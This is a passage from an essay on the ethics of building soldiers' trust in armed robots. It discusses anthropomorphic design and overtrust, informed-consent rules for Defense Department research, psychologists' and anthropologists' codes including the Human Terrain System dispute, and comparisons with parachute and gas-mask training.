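| Giving its true error rate in conditions like the soldiers' own | More trust | Less trust |
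| Letting soldiers test it in hard conditions | More trust | Less trust |
| Showing only its successes | More trust | More trust |
| Giving it a friendly face or voice | More trust, if any effect | More trust, if any effect |

An honestly reported error rate can still mislead if it comes from easy tests, and soldiers may not know how to apply it to the case in front of them. But they can ask who ran the tests and compare the rate with their own experience, whereas a machine's face gives them no claim about its performance to question.

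The blog post *Trusting Robot Killers* reprints a passage from González's article in which the Air Force's chief scientist is quoted as saying that considerate behaviour by a machine, such as giving notice before an interruption, can improve performance "independent of the actual reliability of the system". González presents this as a way to increase confidence in machines, but the chief scientist's claim is about performance. A soldier has good reason to value a machine that waits until its operator is free, because it is easier to work with, and would be mistaken only in concluding that a considerate machine must also be accurate.

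The case for human likeness is different because the benefit the passage describes is trust itself. The chief scientist warned that "anthropomorphism can also induce overtrust", but did not explain how a designer could increase trust without causing overtrust. A face looks the same on a robot that is right 95 percent of the time as on one that is right 60 percent of the time, so the face alone cannot help a soldier tell them apart. Experiments with lifelike robots have found only limited gains in trust, so the temptation to use them to build trust may fade.

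Some humanlike features carry information. A robot that turns its head towards the doorway it is about to enter shows the squad where it is going, and soldiers can read this faster than text on a screen. A designer could openly defend that feature to the soldiers who use the robot, but would find it harder to defend giving it kind eyes so that they worry less about its aim.

### Research on people who take orders

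A customer who dislikes how a machine behaves can buy another, but a soldier may have to attend a training course, carry a robot and follow it into a building. A commander can order all of this but cannot make the soldier believe that the robot works, so armed forces have a reason to try persuasion. Soldiers have a strong claim to be told the truth, since they cannot opt out if someone misleads them.

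Rank also affects what soldiers tell researchers. Brennan told Chambers that he had asked Marshall whether the men in the bunkers were giving objective answers or saying what they thought a general wanted to hear. Marshall replied something like "It's the best we can do." Soldiers are in a similar position when they fill in a questionnaire about a robot that their commanding officer has just praised.

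US research rules are meant to limit this pressure. A federal statute generally bars the Defense Department from paying for experiments on people who have not given informed consent in advance. The department's Instruction 3216.02 also forbids superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to take part and from being present when researchers recruit members of their unit or ask for consent. If a study involves more than minimal risk and researchers recruit soldiers in a group, an independent ombudsman must attend to check that the researchers explain clearly that participation is voluntary.

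These protections cover research, which federal rules define as a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. Ordinary training and issuing equipment do not count. Researchers would therefore need consent to test whether a friendly voice makes 50 soldiers trust a robot more, but the Army could then issue the robot to 50,000 soldiers without asking any of them.

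An army could not sensibly let each soldier veto each piece of equipment. But without needing anyone's consent, it could tell soldiers which features designers added to increase trust and give them the machine's test results.

### Professional codes and the Human Terrain System

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive research participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no honest method is feasible, and they have to explain the deception afterwards. This rule is relevant to experiments like those with Marines and cadets, in which researchers secretly steered supposedly autonomous robots. The code also requires psychologists who provide services through an organisation to tell the people directly affected what the services are for and who will see the information. On a natural reading, a psychologist who ran a course to increase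 soldiers' trust in a weapon would have to tell them that this was its purpose.

The code does not forbid military work or work on persuasion. It also does not bind engineers who choose a robot's voice or officers who turn a psychologist's findings into drills.

Anthropologists have argued about military work more fiercely. The American Anthropological Association's current principles begin with doing no harm and call for openness and informed consent. The association's hardest recent test was the Human Terrain System, a US Army programme that from 2007 attached social scientists to combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders about local people. Supporters said that officers who understood a village would use less force there. One brigade commander who favoured the programme estimated that his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent, but he had no comparison group.

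The association's executive board declared its disapproval of the programme in 2007, arguing that villagers could not freely refuse to talk to researchers who arrived with armed troops, and that the information might help the military choose targets. In 2009 a commission of the association concluded that work under these conditions was not a legitimate professional use of anthropology. The Army continued the programme until 2014. González, who is suspicious of trust research, had earlier been a leading critic of the programme and helped to found a group that asked anthropologists to pledge not to take part in such work.

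The precedent applies only in part. Unlike villagers in a war zone, who could be killed because of what researchers wrote down, soldiers have joined the US Army and stand to gain from research that makes their equipment safer. But in both cases the military sets the purpose of the work, and the people studied may find it hard to refuse. Trust research can also affect people who take no part in it. If soldiers rely too much on an armed robot, nearby civilians bear much of the risk, and the soldiers' consent to the research does not protect them.

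The dispute also showed that a professional body can do little alone. The association could embarrass the programme and discourage its members from joining, but the Army could hire other people. A code of ethics for trust research would have more effect if the Pentagon wrote the code's main requirements into contracts and training rules.

### Parachutes, gas masks and comrades

Defenders of trust training can reply that armies have always done something like it. Few people would jump from an aircraft without preparation, and people don't generally consider parachute training manipulative. Recruits also learn to depend on their rifles, their gas masks and one another.

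Much of this training works by providing evidence. Recruits put on gas masks, enter a chamber full of tear gas, and then take the masks off. They learn within seconds that the mask had been working, and they would also have found out if it leaked. US Army parachute riggers have to be ready to jump with any parachute they have packed, which gives them a personal reason to pack carefully and gives other soldiers a reason to believe that they did. Suppliers could similarly stand in front of their own armed robots during trials, if the robots were safe enough for this to be allowed.

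Trust between comrades is a harder case, because armies build it partly through songs, uniforms and shared hardship, none of which shows that a particular soldier is competent. If those methods are acceptable, it may seem inconsistent to object to giving a robot a name and a friendly voice. One difference is that being trusted can make a recruit more reliable, since he has a reason to train harder and to stay when he would rather run, but it does not make a robot work any better.
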